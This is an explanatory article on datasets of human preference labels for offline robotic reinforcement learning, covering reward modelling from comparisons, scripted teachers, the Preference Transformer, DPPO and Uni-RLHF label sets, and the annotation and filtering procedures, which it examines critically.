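# Real human preference labels for offline and robotic reinforcement learning benchmarks

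## What are preference labels, and how do they train a simulated robot?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, through trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. For a simulated robot, the state is mostly a list of joint positions and speeds, and the action is a set of forces at the joints. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to maximize the total reward over time.

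A preference label records which of two short clips of a robot a person judged better. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person labels a few hundred pairs of clips, a neural network learns a reward function from the labels, and the robot trains on that function. This is useful because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not put into a formula, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward function by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A simple formula over the robot's sensors captures the intention only roughly, and an agent that maximises it may do something its designer never wanted.

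Researchers mostly test the method on simulated benchmarks that already have a hand-written reward function, called the task reward. They hide this reward from the agent during training, then use it to score the result. Until about 2023, they usually also used it to generate the labels, with a short program comparing the two clips in place of a person.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, with no new trials during training. The recordings are sequences of states and actions, often totalling a million steps. To get labels, researchers take short segments from the recordings and show an annotator two of them side by side, which is called a query. The annotator answers that the first segment is better, the second is better, or they are equal. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) drew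 their pairs at random and used segments of 100 steps, or three seconds of video.

The reward model is a neural network $\hat r$ that assigns a number to each time step. Training it on comparisons takes a rule that links rewards to choices, and the usual one comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on ranking from paired comparisons. Add up the predicted rewards over each segment. The probability that a person prefers the first segment $\sigma^1$ to the second segment $\sigma^2$ is then

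$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other, and the gap between two summed rewards predicts how often people choose one clip over the other.

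Write $\mu$ for the label: 1 if the annotator preferred the first segment, 0 if the second, 0.5 for a tie. Training adjusts the network to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible, averaged over all labelled queries:

$$L = -\left[\mu \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-\mu) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

If the predicted rewards sum to 2.0 over the first segment and 1.0 over the second, the formula gives $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1})$, or a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. If the annotator chose the first segment, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, about 1.31, and training moves the two sums closer together and eventually makes the second larger. If the annotator marked a tie, the loss is 0.81, and it would be lowest, at 0.69, if the sums were equal.

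Only the difference between the sums matters, so adding the same constant to every step's reward changes no prediction, and the labels don't determine the reward's zero point. They also only weakly constrain its scale, because a network that already orders every pair correctly can lower the loss further just by scaling up all its rewards.

Wrong labels are a separate problem. As the gap between two sums grows, the formula's probability approaches certainty, but a tired annotator still sometimes presses the wrong key. At a gap of 10, one such mistake adds about 10 to the loss, as much as thirty-odd correct labels in the example above. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which limits the loss from a single mistake to about 3.

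The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by adding up rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally. A network that predicts such rewards is called a Markovian reward model. Kim and colleagues doubted both assumptions, since viewers see a clip in order and remember its striking moments. Their transformer, an example of a sequence reward model, bases each step's reward on the steps before it and learns a weight for each step.

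### From rewards to a policy

The fitted reward model then assigns a reward to every step of the recordings, including those no annotator saw. This is a large extrapolation, because a hundred queries with two 100-step segments each cover at most 20,000 steps, or 1% of a dataset of two million.

The labels don't determine the rewards' zero point or scale, so researchers rescale the rewards before passing them to the next algorithm. Kim and colleagues divide them by the gap between the highest and lowest total reward of any recorded trajectory, then multiply by the maximum episode length. In the experiments in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), the same algorithm's total return fell by 17.2% without reward normalisation.

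That algorithm is usually implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine's *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). Ordinary Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, by assuming that the agent will take the best possible action at the next step. With fixed data this goes wrong. The best possible action may be one that the recordings do not contain, the network has to guess its value, and the policy heads for whichever guesses are too high. An online agent would try the action and find out. IQL avoids the problem by never evaluating an action outside the recordings. It fits three networks:

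1. A value $V(s)$ for each state, which estimates how well the better recorded actions do there. The fit penalises underestimates more than overestimates, by a setting $\tau$ between 0.5 and 1. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, then $\tau = 0.5$ gives the average, 5, and $\tau = 0.9$ gives 9.
2. The action values $Q(s,a)$, which the algorithm fits by least squares to $\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$. Here $s'$ is the next recorded state and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts the future.
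3. The policy, which imitates the recorded actions with weights $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$. Actions that beat the state's value count for more, and a larger $\beta$ sharpens the preference.

The learned reward is used directly only in the second fit. If $\beta$ is near zero, the third fit is close to plain imitation of the data, whatever the reward.

Finally the policy runs in the simulator and collects the task reward that it never saw in training. To make tasks comparable, researchers convert the total into a normalised score:

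$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100, though scores above 100 are possible. The formula comes from the benchmark collection *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020). On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the expert's return was 3,234, and a policy that only imitated mediocre recordings reached 924, for a score of 29.0. The expert for the walking robots is a policy trained online with the task reward, while the expert score for the maze and kitchen tasks is an estimate of the maximum possible score.

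### The tasks and their datasets

Six groups of tasks recur in this literature, the first four of them from D4RL.

**Locomotion.** HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d are robots that move in a vertical plane and must run, hop or walk forward. In Hopper and Walker2d, the task reward combines forward speed with a bonus for staying upright and a penalty for effort.

In **AntMaze**, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. The task reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Many recordings show the robot walking to other places, so a good policy has to combine parts of several trips.

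**Adroit.** A simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball.

In **Franka Kitchen**, a robot arm has to put kitchen objects into a given arrangement, such as the microwave open and the kettle on the right burner.

In **Robosuite**, another simulated arm lifts a cube or drops a can into a bin. The recordings come from people who steered the arm remotely, and the usual measure is the success rate.

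**Meta-World** is a suite of manipulation tasks, also measured by success rate. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference methods, uses two of them, Button Press and Sweep Into.

The same robot comes with several sets of recordings, and the suffix in the dataset's name gives their origin.

| Suffix | Tasks | What the recordings contain |
|---|---|---|
| medium | locomotion | a million steps from a policy whose training stopped early |
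| medium-replay | locomotion | everything the agent did in training up to that medium level |
| medium-expert | locomotion | equal parts expert and weaker behaviour, two million steps |
| play / diverse | AntMaze | trips between hand-picked places / between random places |
| human / cloned | Adroit | 25 human demonstrations per task / an equal mix of these and the output of a policy that imitates them |
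| complete / partial / mixed | Kitchen | the whole task in order / some full solutions among unrelated actions / no full solution |
| ph / mh | Robosuite | one skilled operator / six operators of varying skill |

The annotator's work depends on the dataset. A medium-replay set contains a lot of stumbling, while a medium-expert set contains many pairs in which one clip is plainly better or both are equally good.

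### The scripted teacher

A scripted teacher is a program that answers queries by adding up the task reward over each segment and choosing the segment with the larger sum. It can label any number of queries for free, and anyone who reruns it on the same queries gets the same labels.

The first preference labels in deep reinforcement learning came from people. Christiano and colleagues trained eight simulated robots on 700 human comparisons each, using clips one to two seconds long. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the answers, taking three to five seconds for each, and one author labelled two of the tasks because time was short. Human answers were generally between half as efficient and equally efficient as those from a scripted teacher, but they worked better on the four-legged Ant, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stood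 upright. Christiano and colleagues also removed the penalty on large joint forces from the task rewards, because a viewer cannot see forces in a video.

In this online setup, the agent keeps generating new behaviour and the queries come from its current behaviour, so labels from one run fit the next run badly. Every additional algorithm, setting or repetition therefore needs hours of new human labelling. The effect is visible in the paper's plots, where the curves for scripted labels average several runs but those for human labels show only one.

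Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, applied the procedure to recorded data. They drew the queries from a fixed dataset, fitted the reward, relabelled every recorded step and trained a policy offline with an algorithm related to IQL. They used scripted labels to compare ways of choosing queries, but an author answered the queries for one new behaviour, making a point circle a maze counter-clockwise. They also found that on many D4RL tasks the policy did about as well with a reward of zero everywhere, so a good score on those tasks is weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

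Lee and colleagues judged real human input prohibitive for a benchmark, because it makes testing many algorithms too slow. They also thought a teacher that never errs unrealistic, and they built six simulated ones:

- **Oracle** always prefers the segment with the larger task reward.
- **Stoc** chooses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so at a gap of 1 it picks the better segment 73% of the time.
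- **Mistake** flips 10% of its answers.
- **Skip** declines to answer if both segments earn too little.
- **Equal** reports a tie if the sums are close.
- **Myopic** discounts each earlier step by a further 10%, so a step ten before the end counts for about a third of the last one.

Each of the other five teachers differs from Oracle in one respect, which isolates the effect of that error. The two algorithms tested coped well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. All six teachers still start from the task reward. They can misreport it, ignore parts of it or look only at its last steps, but none of them labels according to a different goal.

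The same function is therefore used to generate the labels and later to evaluate the policy. A high score shows that a method can recover a known function from comparisons made with that function. The comparisons also fit the standard reward model unusually well, because the scripted teacher adds up the rewards from each step with equal weight, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. A person who sees a robot cover a lot of ground and then fall may not judge it that way. Kim and colleagues found that scripted and human teachers often disagreed, and concluded that tests on scripted teachers can mislead.

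The task reward still gives a number that anyone can check, and without one it is hard to say which of two methods is better. Kim and colleagues used it to evaluate even the policies trained on human labels, reasoning that the labels came from experts who knew the tasks.

Recorded data removed much of the practical difficulty of using human labels. In the offline setting the segments never change, so researchers can use one set of human answers to test every later method.

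## Which sets of real human labels exist?

Three research groups have built benchmarks from people's answers to queries on these fixed recordings. Kim and colleagues labelled the first set themselves to test Preference Transformer. An, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that skips the reward model in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. They needed labels for HalfCheetah and Franka Kitchen, which the first set leaves out, and also did the labelling themselves. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 people to answer 62,000 queries.

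The first two sets contain expert labels from researchers who knew the tasks. The third contains crowdsourced labels from paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning.

| Labels from | Recordings | Queries per dataset | Steps per segment | Queries in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | AntMaze medium (play, diverse) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| | AntMaze large (play, diverse) | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
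| | Hopper, Walker2d medium-replay | 500 | 100 | 1,000 |
| | Hopper, Walker2d medium-expert | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| | Robosuite lift and can, one skilled operator | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| | Robosuite lift and can, six operators | 500 | 100 | 1,000 |
| An and colleagues | HalfCheetah medium-replay | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| | HalfCheetah medium-expert, Kitchen partial, Kitchen mixed | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Yuan and colleagues | HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d (medium, medium-replay, medium-expert) | 2,000 | 200 | 18,000 |
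| | AntMaze, six datasets | 2,000 | 200 | 12,000 |
| | Adroit pen, door, hammer (human, cloned) | 2,000 | 50 | 12,000 |
| | Three driving scenarios | 2,000 | 50 | 6,000 |
| | Five Atari games | 2,000 | 40 | 10,000 |
| | A two-legged walker, compared on five attributes | 4,000 | 200 | 4,000 |

### Labels from the researchers themselves

Kim and colleagues did not hire crowd workers because they thought control tasks need better feedback than language tasks do, from people who know the domain, and they expected answers from a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to be noisy. Training the workers would have helped, but it takes a lot of effort. They left testing with crowd workers to later research.

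Their set has 4,600 queries over 12 datasets. Nearly half are for AntMaze, because each large maze got ten times as many queries as a medium one. The labellers were among the paper's six authors, who also designed the method that the labels were meant to test. There is no evidence that this affected their answers, but using outside labellers would have ruled it out.

The labelling times in the paper are harder to believe. Kim and colleagues report one to two hours for each large-maze and locomotion medium-expert dataset, and at most ten minutes for each of the others. But 500 queries in ten minutes is 1.2 seconds each, and the clips run for three seconds. The 100 medium-expert queries, at an hour or more, would have taken at least 36 seconds each. The query counts are probably right, since An and colleagues give the same ones for the locomotion files they downloaded. Kim and colleagues may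 have swapped the times for the two kinds of locomotion data, but that wouldn't explain the times for the 500-query Robosuite sets. The large-maze times are plausible, because 1,000 queries in one to two hours is about four to seven seconds each, close to the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed.

The Preference Transformer group released more labels than its paper describes. An and colleagues downloaded a set for the Adroit pen task, with 100 queries for each dataset and 100-step segments. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used pen and hammer labels from the same source. The Preference Transformer paper has no Adroit experiments, and its instructions to annotators cover only AntMaze, Hopper, Walker2d and Robosuite. It therefore gives no information on who labelled the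 pen and hammer clips or what criteria they used.

An and colleagues collected labels for another 800 queries. They left out Kitchen's "complete" dataset because its recordings are all successful and nearly identical in quality, so an annotator would have had little to compare.

### Labels from paid workers

Yuan and colleagues wanted to reproduce practical conditions, where labels are cheap and annotators know little about the system. Their workers were 18 to 45 years old and came from many professions. The researchers wrote the instructions and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold.

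Most of the set covers the same benchmarks as the expert labels. Of its 30 tasks, 21 come from D4RL, and these account for 42,000 queries. The driving scenarios, from the SMARTS simulator, are cruising on a straight road, avoiding a dangerous lane change and turning left at a crossing. The Atari games are Boxing, Breakout, Enduro, Pong and Q*bert.

The walker labels cover five attributes and include no overall preference between clips. For each pair, the worker judged separately which robot moved faster, took longer strides, favoured its left leg more, held its torso higher and looked more human. The 4,000 queries therefore contain 20,000 judgements.

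Yuan and colleagues describe the set as "more than 15 million steps", which is easy to misread as 15 million labels. The figure follows from the number of queries and the segment lengths:

- Locomotion and AntMaze: 15 tasks × 2,000 queries × 200 steps = 6.0 million
- Adroit and driving: 9 tasks × 2,000 queries × 50 steps = 0.9 million
- Atari: 5 tasks × 2,000 queries × 40 steps = 0.4 million
- Walker attributes: 4,000 queries × 200 steps = 0.8 million

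That makes 8.1 million steps. Each query shows two segments, so the total is 16.2 million, or about 260 steps for every query answered.

The set took much less human effort than readers might expect from the headline number. Each clip lasts two to four seconds. If both clips of a query play at once, watching the whole collection takes 60 hours, or 36 minutes for each of 100 workers, plus the time to decide.

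Many of the 16 million steps are also repeats. An Adroit "human" dataset contains 25 demonstrations, and 2,000 queries with two 50-step segments each need 200,000 steps. Without repetition, every demonstration would have to last 8,000 steps, or about nine minutes at the clips' 15 frames per second. Hammering in a nail takes far less time than that, so the workers must have seen the same footage many times in different pairings. On the large datasets, the extra queries do increase coverage. Yuan and colleagues' 2,000 queries cover up to 40% of a locomotion medium-expert dataset, compared with at most 1% for Kim and colleagues' 100.

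The paper lists 30 tasks, while the project's website, *Uni-RLHF* (2024), lists 32. The paper also describes two tasks that are not in its list of datasets, and adding them would give 32. In these tasks, workers watched clips of a point moving through two mazes and marked key moments, such as turns, rather than comparing clips.

A more serious gap is that human labels may not exist for the Adroit "expert" datasets, which contain recordings of a skilled policy. Yuan and colleagues report scores for crowdsourced labels on the expert versions of pen, door and hammer, but neither their list of labelled datasets nor their instructions to workers includes these three. They may have collected labels that they did not list, or they may have applied a reward model trained on the human or cloned recordings. The difference matters because, with IQL and a transformer reward model, the three expert datasets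 supply 73% of the summed score behind the Adroit average. On door and hammer, the scores for the human and cloned versions are all below 4, while those for the expert versions are above 100.

The project released its labels in stages. The release notes of its code repository, *Clean Offline RLHF* (2024), date the first code to 22 February 2024. The driving data and labels followed a month later in a separate branch.

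### Comparing expert and crowdsourced labels

Counting the pen and hammer files, fourteen datasets have both kinds of label: four AntMaze, six locomotion and four Adroit. All the Robosuite and Kitchen labels in the table come from experts.

These sets have no queries in common, so they cannot show how often an expert and a paid worker disagree about the same pair of clips. Kim and colleagues used 100-step segments throughout, while Yuan and colleagues used segments of 200 or 50 steps on the shared tasks. A researcher can train one policy on each set and compare the scores, but any difference could come from the annotators, the number of queries or the length of the clips.

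The sets are also less independent than they look. Kim and colleagues told Walker2d annotators to mark down a robot that is about to fall or walks abnormally, for instance on one leg, even if it has travelled further. Yuan and colleagues gave their workers the same rule and example, and An and colleagues deliberately followed Kim and colleagues' procedure. If policies trained on the three sets behave alike, this may be partly because the annotators used nearly the same criteria.

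An "expert label" in Yuan and colleagues' paper may not come from a human, because they write that the scripted teacher's labels "can be considered as expert labels".

All three groups define a record as just the two segments and the answer, without the annotator's identity. This omission matters little when a few colleagues label everything, but more when 100 strangers do. A learning method cannot use these records alone to detect a careless worker and give that worker's answers less weight.

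### How much does the number of labels matter?

On most of the datasets they share, the expert sets have 100 or 500 queries and the crowdsourced set has 2,000. The evidence on how many labels are enough is limited and conflicting.

An and colleagues cut Kim and colleagues' 500 labels for Walker2d medium-replay to 100, because they found that 100 gave reasonable performance. They also varied the number of labels on Hopper medium-replay, where Preference Transformer with 200 labels produced a robot that stood still instead of hopping.

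Yuan and colleagues collected new crowdsourced labels for a small test of query selection, with three training runs per condition. On Hopper medium-replay, IQL with a Markovian reward model scored 42.8 with labels for 100 randomly chosen queries, compared with 87.1 in their main experiment, which used the dataset's full set of labels. The score rose to 63.3 when they instead started with 20 random queries and twice added the 40 on which several reward models disagreed most, again for a total of 100.

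The transformer reward model scored only 22.7 on the same recordings even with the full set of labels, so a shortage of labels was evidently not what limited its score.

The second half of the test, on AntMaze, is best ignored because it appears to contain a copying error. Two of its three results, those for random and entropy-based selection, match numbers from the paper's main results to the second decimal, including the standard deviations, and one of those numbers belongs to a different learning algorithm.

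### Who reuses the labels?

At least two other groups have used the small expert set. An and colleagues took its Hopper, Walker2d and pen labels. They left out the AntMaze labels, which are nearly half of Kim and colleagues' labels, because of a bug in D4RL. The AntMaze recordings have a new goal for every trip, but the test environment always uses the same goal.

Gao and colleagues tested a reward model that accounts for what happens after each step. They used Kim and colleagues' human labels for eight datasets, covering Hopper, Walker2d, pen and hammer. For four Meta-World tasks they used scripted labels that other researchers had released, so a third of their main benchmark still depends on the task reward. They also fitted a reward model to comparisons from one dataset, such as medium-expert, and applied it to recordings of a different quality, such as medium, a use the labels' collectors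 had not planned.

Some human labels can't be reused. Kim and colleagues answered 300 queries to teach Hopper a double backflip, and Yuan and colleagues used 200 to teach a walker repeated front flips. Both experiments were online, so each set of labels is tied to a single run.

Sharing labels also lets researchers copy published scores instead of rerunning older methods, which is risky because reruns can give very different scores. On Hopper medium-replay, Kim and colleagues reported 11.6 for the Markovian reward model, but Gao and colleagues got 64.3 when they reran it. Two later papers also differ widely on the pen task with human demonstrations. An and colleagues trained Preference Transformer with IQL on the released labels and got 53.0, with a standard deviation of 31.7 over five runs. Gao and colleagues used the same labels, reward model and learning algorithm and got 11.2. They point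 to design choices such as reward normalisation, which they found can change the results considerably.

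## How are the labels collected and checked?

The researchers who labeled the two expert sets knew the tasks and what behavior they wanted, which was a simple safeguard. To get usable answers from about 100 people who had never worked with robots, Yuan and colleagues built a web platform, also called Uni-RLHF, wrote rules for judging each task, and compared some of the workers' answers with their own.

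### One query on the Uni-RLHF platform

For a query from Hopper medium-replay, the platform's query sampler picks two 200-step segments from the recordings. The platform renders each segment as a four-second video and shows both videos in the worker's browser with a description of the task. The worker chooses the left clip, the right clip or "equal". The platform's feedback translator converts the choice to (1, 0) if the left clip is better, (0, 1) if the right clip is better, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. It stores these numbers with the two segments in a shared database, so many workers can label at once. The first number is the label $\mu$ in the reward model's loss function, so training can use it directly.

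The same format could record finer preferences. An annotator who finds the left clip only slightly better could enter (0.75, 0.25), and the loss function would not need to change. Yuan and colleagues gave their workers only the three options.

Paid crowdworkers saw the locomotion robots move one and a half times as fast as the experts did. Kim and colleagues showed experts 100-step clips lasting three seconds, or about 33 steps per second, while Yuan and colleagues showed crowdworkers locomotion clips at 50 steps per second. Neither group reports testing whether playback speed changed the answers.

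A researcher can add a new set of recordings by writing three functions to load the data, draw segments from it, and turn a segment into video. The platform supports more tasks than Yuan and colleagues had labelled. For example, it supports 26 Atari games, of which they used five.

Besides comparisons, it can collect four other kinds of feedback:

- **Attribute feedback:** the worker compares two clips separately on several qualities, such as speed and stride length. The walker labels have this form.
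- **Evaluative feedback:** the worker watches one clip and rates it good, average or bad.
- **Visual feedback:** the worker marks the objects in an image that matter for the task. For Atari games, a detector first outlines every object, and the worker removes the irrelevant ones.
- **Keypoint feedback:** the worker marks the important moments in one clip, such as picking up a key.

Yuan and colleagues ran large experiments only with comparisons. They also tried attribute feedback on the walker and keypoint feedback on the medium and large point mazes. For the keypoint feedback, a network learned to predict the nearest key moment, and the policy took that prediction as an extra input. The normalised score rose from 59.5 to 131.7 in the medium maze and from 97.1 to 150.6 in the large one. Only the gain in the medium maze is clear, because there were three runs each and the standard deviation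 in the large maze was 60.

In the platform's offline mode, described above, people label fixed recordings. In online mode, they label while the robot is still training. Earlier online methods mostly paused training until the answers arrived. Uni-RLHF instead puts new segments in a queue, and workers can answer at any time while training continues. To teach the walker front flips, Yuan and colleagues first let it explore for 20,000 steps without labels. The platform then added 20 random pairs to the queue every 10,000 steps. After every 50 answers, it refitted the reward model and recomputed the rewards of all stored experience, so the 200 answers allowed four refits.

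### Choosing which clips to compare

The simplest sampler picks pairs at random, which wastes some labels on pairs where the reward model could already predict the answer. As alternatives, Uni-RLHF offers a disagreement sampler, a scheduled sampler that favours the robot's recent behaviour during online training, and an interface for custom sampling rules. Yuan and colleagues used that interface to build an entropy sampler and compared it with random and disagreement sampling in their small test, which used 100 new crowdsourced labels per condition.

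The entropy sampler chooses its pairs in the same rounds as the disagreement sampler, but it selects pairs whose predicted outcome is close to 50:50 rather than those on which several reward models make different predictions.

If three reward models each give the left clip a 50% chance of being preferred, entropy is at its maximum and disagreement is zero. The clips may be equally good, in which case one more label teaches the models little. If the predictions are 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the models cannot all be right, and a label helps show which one is.

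The table shows the normalised scores of IQL with a Markovian reward model, as the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Dataset | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 42.75 ± 5.27 | 63.28 ± 8.58 | 44.53 ± 6.83 |
| AntMaze medium-diverse | 46.95 ± 11.91 | 64.43 ± 6.57 | 62.69 ± 7.51 |

On Hopper, disagreement sampling gained 20 points over random choice, while entropy sampling gained less than 2, well within the spread between runs. This fits the explanation above, but it is only one dataset. Yuan and colleagues also seem to have collected a single set of 100 labels per sampler and repeated only the training. If so, the standard deviations don't include the variation from which 100 pairs were selected, which could be considerable with so few labels.

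The apparent copying error is in the AntMaze row and affects the random and entropy scores. If the disagreement score is correct, 100 labels chosen by disagreement did as well as the full 2,000, with which IQL scored 62.69, but the comparison with 100 random labels is missing.

Yuan and colleagues mention that disagreement sampling takes some extra computing, because the reward models have to be refitted between rounds. Another drawback for a shared set of labels is that the method selects pairs on which particular reward models disagree, while researchers will use the labels to train other kinds of models.

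### What did the annotators look for?

Every worker read a description of the task with rules for choosing between clips. In Hopper, the goal is to move as far to the right as possible while using little energy, and the worker applies these rules:

1. If both robots hop steadily, the one that travels further is better.
2. If one hops normally and the other is off balance, lands unsteadily or is about to fall, the one that hops normally is better.
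3. If both are in trouble, the better one is the robot that keeps a normal posture for longer or travels further.
4. If these rules don't settle the matter, the worker may choose "equal".

The Walker2d rules are nearly the same, but a robot about to fall loses even if it has travelled further. Kim and colleagues had given themselves much the same instructions.

| Situation | Kim and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
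|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d: one robot unsteady | the unsteady robot gets lower priority, even if it went further | the steady robot is better |
| Hopper, Walker2d: both steady | greater distance | greater distance |
| Hopper, Walker2d: both unsteady | greater distance, if about equally unsteady | longer normal posture or greater distance |
| AntMaze: one robot fallen or heading the wrong way | that robot gets lower priority, even if it is closer to the goal | the robot that walks normally is better |
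| AntMaze: both walking normally | greater distance moved | smaller distance to the goal |

The two rules in the last row can produce opposite labels. Suppose one ant walks one metre and ends two metres from the goal, while another walks three metres and ends ten metres away. An annotator following the rules literally would prefer the second ant under Kim and colleagues' rule and the first under Yuan and colleagues' rule. A method that does better with one set of AntMaze labels than with the other may do so because of this difference in wording, even if both groups of annotators worked carefully.

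The rule for two unsteady robots is also unclear when one stays upright longer but the other gets further before it falls, so the worker has to decide which matters more. This is likely to come up often in the medium-replay recordings, where the robots stumble.

Both groups told annotators that the robot should use little energy, but neither gave them a rule for judging energy use. Since a video doesn't show joint forces, the locomotion labels probably contain little information about it.

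For other tasks, workers who follow the rules do little more than measure. In the door task, the better clip is the one in which the door ends up open wider, or the faster one if the angles are equal. In Breakout, Enduro and Q*bert, the better clip is the one with more points. The scripted teacher adds up the same points, so a worker who follows the instructions is estimating the task reward by eye. Yuan and colleagues asked workers to play each Atari game for at least ten minutes before labeling, which helps them see what earns points. But each Atari clip lasts only two seconds, and in many pairs the score may not change in either clip.

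Some rules override the answer an untrained viewer might well give. In the hammer task, a clip in which the nail is fully driven in from the start beats one in which the hand is still hammering. Without that rule, many people would presumably choose the hammering clip. Similarly, in the pen task, a pen already in position beats one that the hand is still turning. With these rules, workers judge how close the robot is to completing the task, which is also what the reward at each time step has to measure.

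The crowdsourced labels therefore mostly record how well 100 people could apply the researchers' criterion, and much less what those people would have preferred without instructions. This is reasonable if the aim is to train a robot to do what its designers want, but it means that some differences between the human labels and the scripted teacher come from the instructions. For example, the locomotion task reward adds speed and a bonus for staying upright, so a robot that covers enough ground can outscore a steadier one. Under the Walker2d labeling instructions, the less steady robot can't be preferred, however far it goes.

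The attribute labels for the walker depend more on the viewer's judgment. Speed and torso height are again measurements, but for "humanness" workers chose the clip that looked closer to human movement, guided only by the rule that falling, shaking or standing unsteadily counts against a clip. Neither the task reward nor an expert's measurement can provide the right answer, so Yuan and colleagues checked the result with people. They trained a policy on the attribute labels, had it walk at three target levels of humanness, and showed the three videos to five evaluators who did not know which was which. All five identified the most human-like walk, and four identified the least human-like. If they had been guessing, all five would have identified the most human-like video about once in 243 tries. The workers must therefore have shared some idea of what human walking looks like, although the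 test used only one video per level.

### How did the researchers filter the answers?

Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent bad labels during collection rather than correct for them in training. For each task, they answered five example queries and wrote a detailed analysis of each, which workers read before starting. They also prepared a small validation set with expert answers and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on it. As labels came in, they reviewed them, summarised the common problems and revised the task description.

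The threshold, the size of the validation set and the number of discarded labels are not reported. The first two determine how well the filter screens out weak annotators. Suppose a worker must get 80% of 20 validation queries right. Someone who agrees with the experts 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, and someone who agrees 70% of the time has a 24% chance. With 100 queries, the weaker worker's chance would fall to about 2%.

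Filtering workers with a validation set of this kind also removes honest disagreement along with careless answers. A worker who presses keys at random and one who thinks distance matters more than a wobble will both score badly, and the researchers will discard both sets of answers. The remaining labels are therefore more uniform than the opinions of the full group of workers.

Revising the description partway through labelling also means that early and late workers may have followed different wording. Yuan and colleagues published one version of the instructions for each task and don't say whether they had earlier clips relabelled.

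### What does 98% agreement mean?

Yuan and colleagues tested the procedure on one of the driving tasks, a left turn at a crossing. Experts first labelled 300 segments. Five crowd workers then labelled 100 segments in each of three conditions. In the first, they had only the task description. In the second, they also had the five worked examples, and in the third, the researchers added the filter. Yuan and colleagues report that agreement with the experts improved significantly with each addition and reached 98% with the filter.

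The test is small. Yuan and colleagues give its size as 100 segments, but each query compares two segments. If the 100 segments made 50 pairs, the five workers gave 250 answers per condition, and 98% agreement means about five answers differed from the experts'. If the paper's figure refers to 100 pairs, about ten of 500 answers differed.

It is also hard to tell which part of the procedure produced the improvement. If the same five people worked through the three conditions in order, they had already labelled 200 segments before the last condition began, and practice alone may have made them better. The filter also raises agreement partly because it removes labels that don't match the experts' answers. If five workers agreed with the experts 99%, 98%, 97%, 97% and 80% of the time, their average would be 94%, and dropping the last worker would raise it to 98% without anyone judging a clip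 differently. Filtering is a legitimate way to improve a dataset, but the 98% then describes only the labels that Yuan and colleagues kept, and the workers as a group may have done worse.

Under the published rules for the left-turn driving task, a car that reaches the finish beats one that doesn't, and a car that stays on the road without a collision beats one that leaves it or crashes. Otherwise the faster car is better, though the worker may choose "equal" if the average speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. A short program with access to the cars' positions and speeds could answer nearly every query by these rules. The rules for the other two driving scenarios are less complete. For example, they don't cover the case where both cars keep to the right lane and one is faster by one metre per second, because the difference is too large for a tie and too small for the speed rule,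 which starts at three metres per second.

The worker still has to see what happened in the video, which is sometimes difficult. A 50-step clip covers five seconds of driving, so two cars whose average speeds differ by 0.2 metres per second differ by only one metre in distance travelled. The cars average about ten metres per second on this task, so that is one metre in about fifty. Few of the test pairs can have been that close if the workers got 98% of them right from the video alone.

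The result is good evidence that people with no background in robotics can learn the researchers' criterion on a task with explicit rules. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so on the locomotion tasks, where they have to recognise an abnormal gait or an unsteady landing, or weigh posture against distance when both robots stumble. Yuan and colleagues don't report the same test for Hopper, Walker2d, AntMaze or the hand tasks. They also don't report how often two experts agree, which would show how much agreement is possible on the harder tasks.

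Yuan and colleagues provide an indirect check of the locomotion labels. They plotted how accurately reward models predicted the crowdsourced labels on four of the datasets, and describe the accuracy as high and stable. But they don't make clear whether the models were predicting new queries or the ones they had trained on. Accuracy on the training queries would show very little, because a network can memorise 2,000 labels. High accuracy on new queries would show that the labels follow a pattern, since no model could predict random answers, but not whether the workers had understood the instructions or had all misread them in the same way.

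### A tool for studying the annotators

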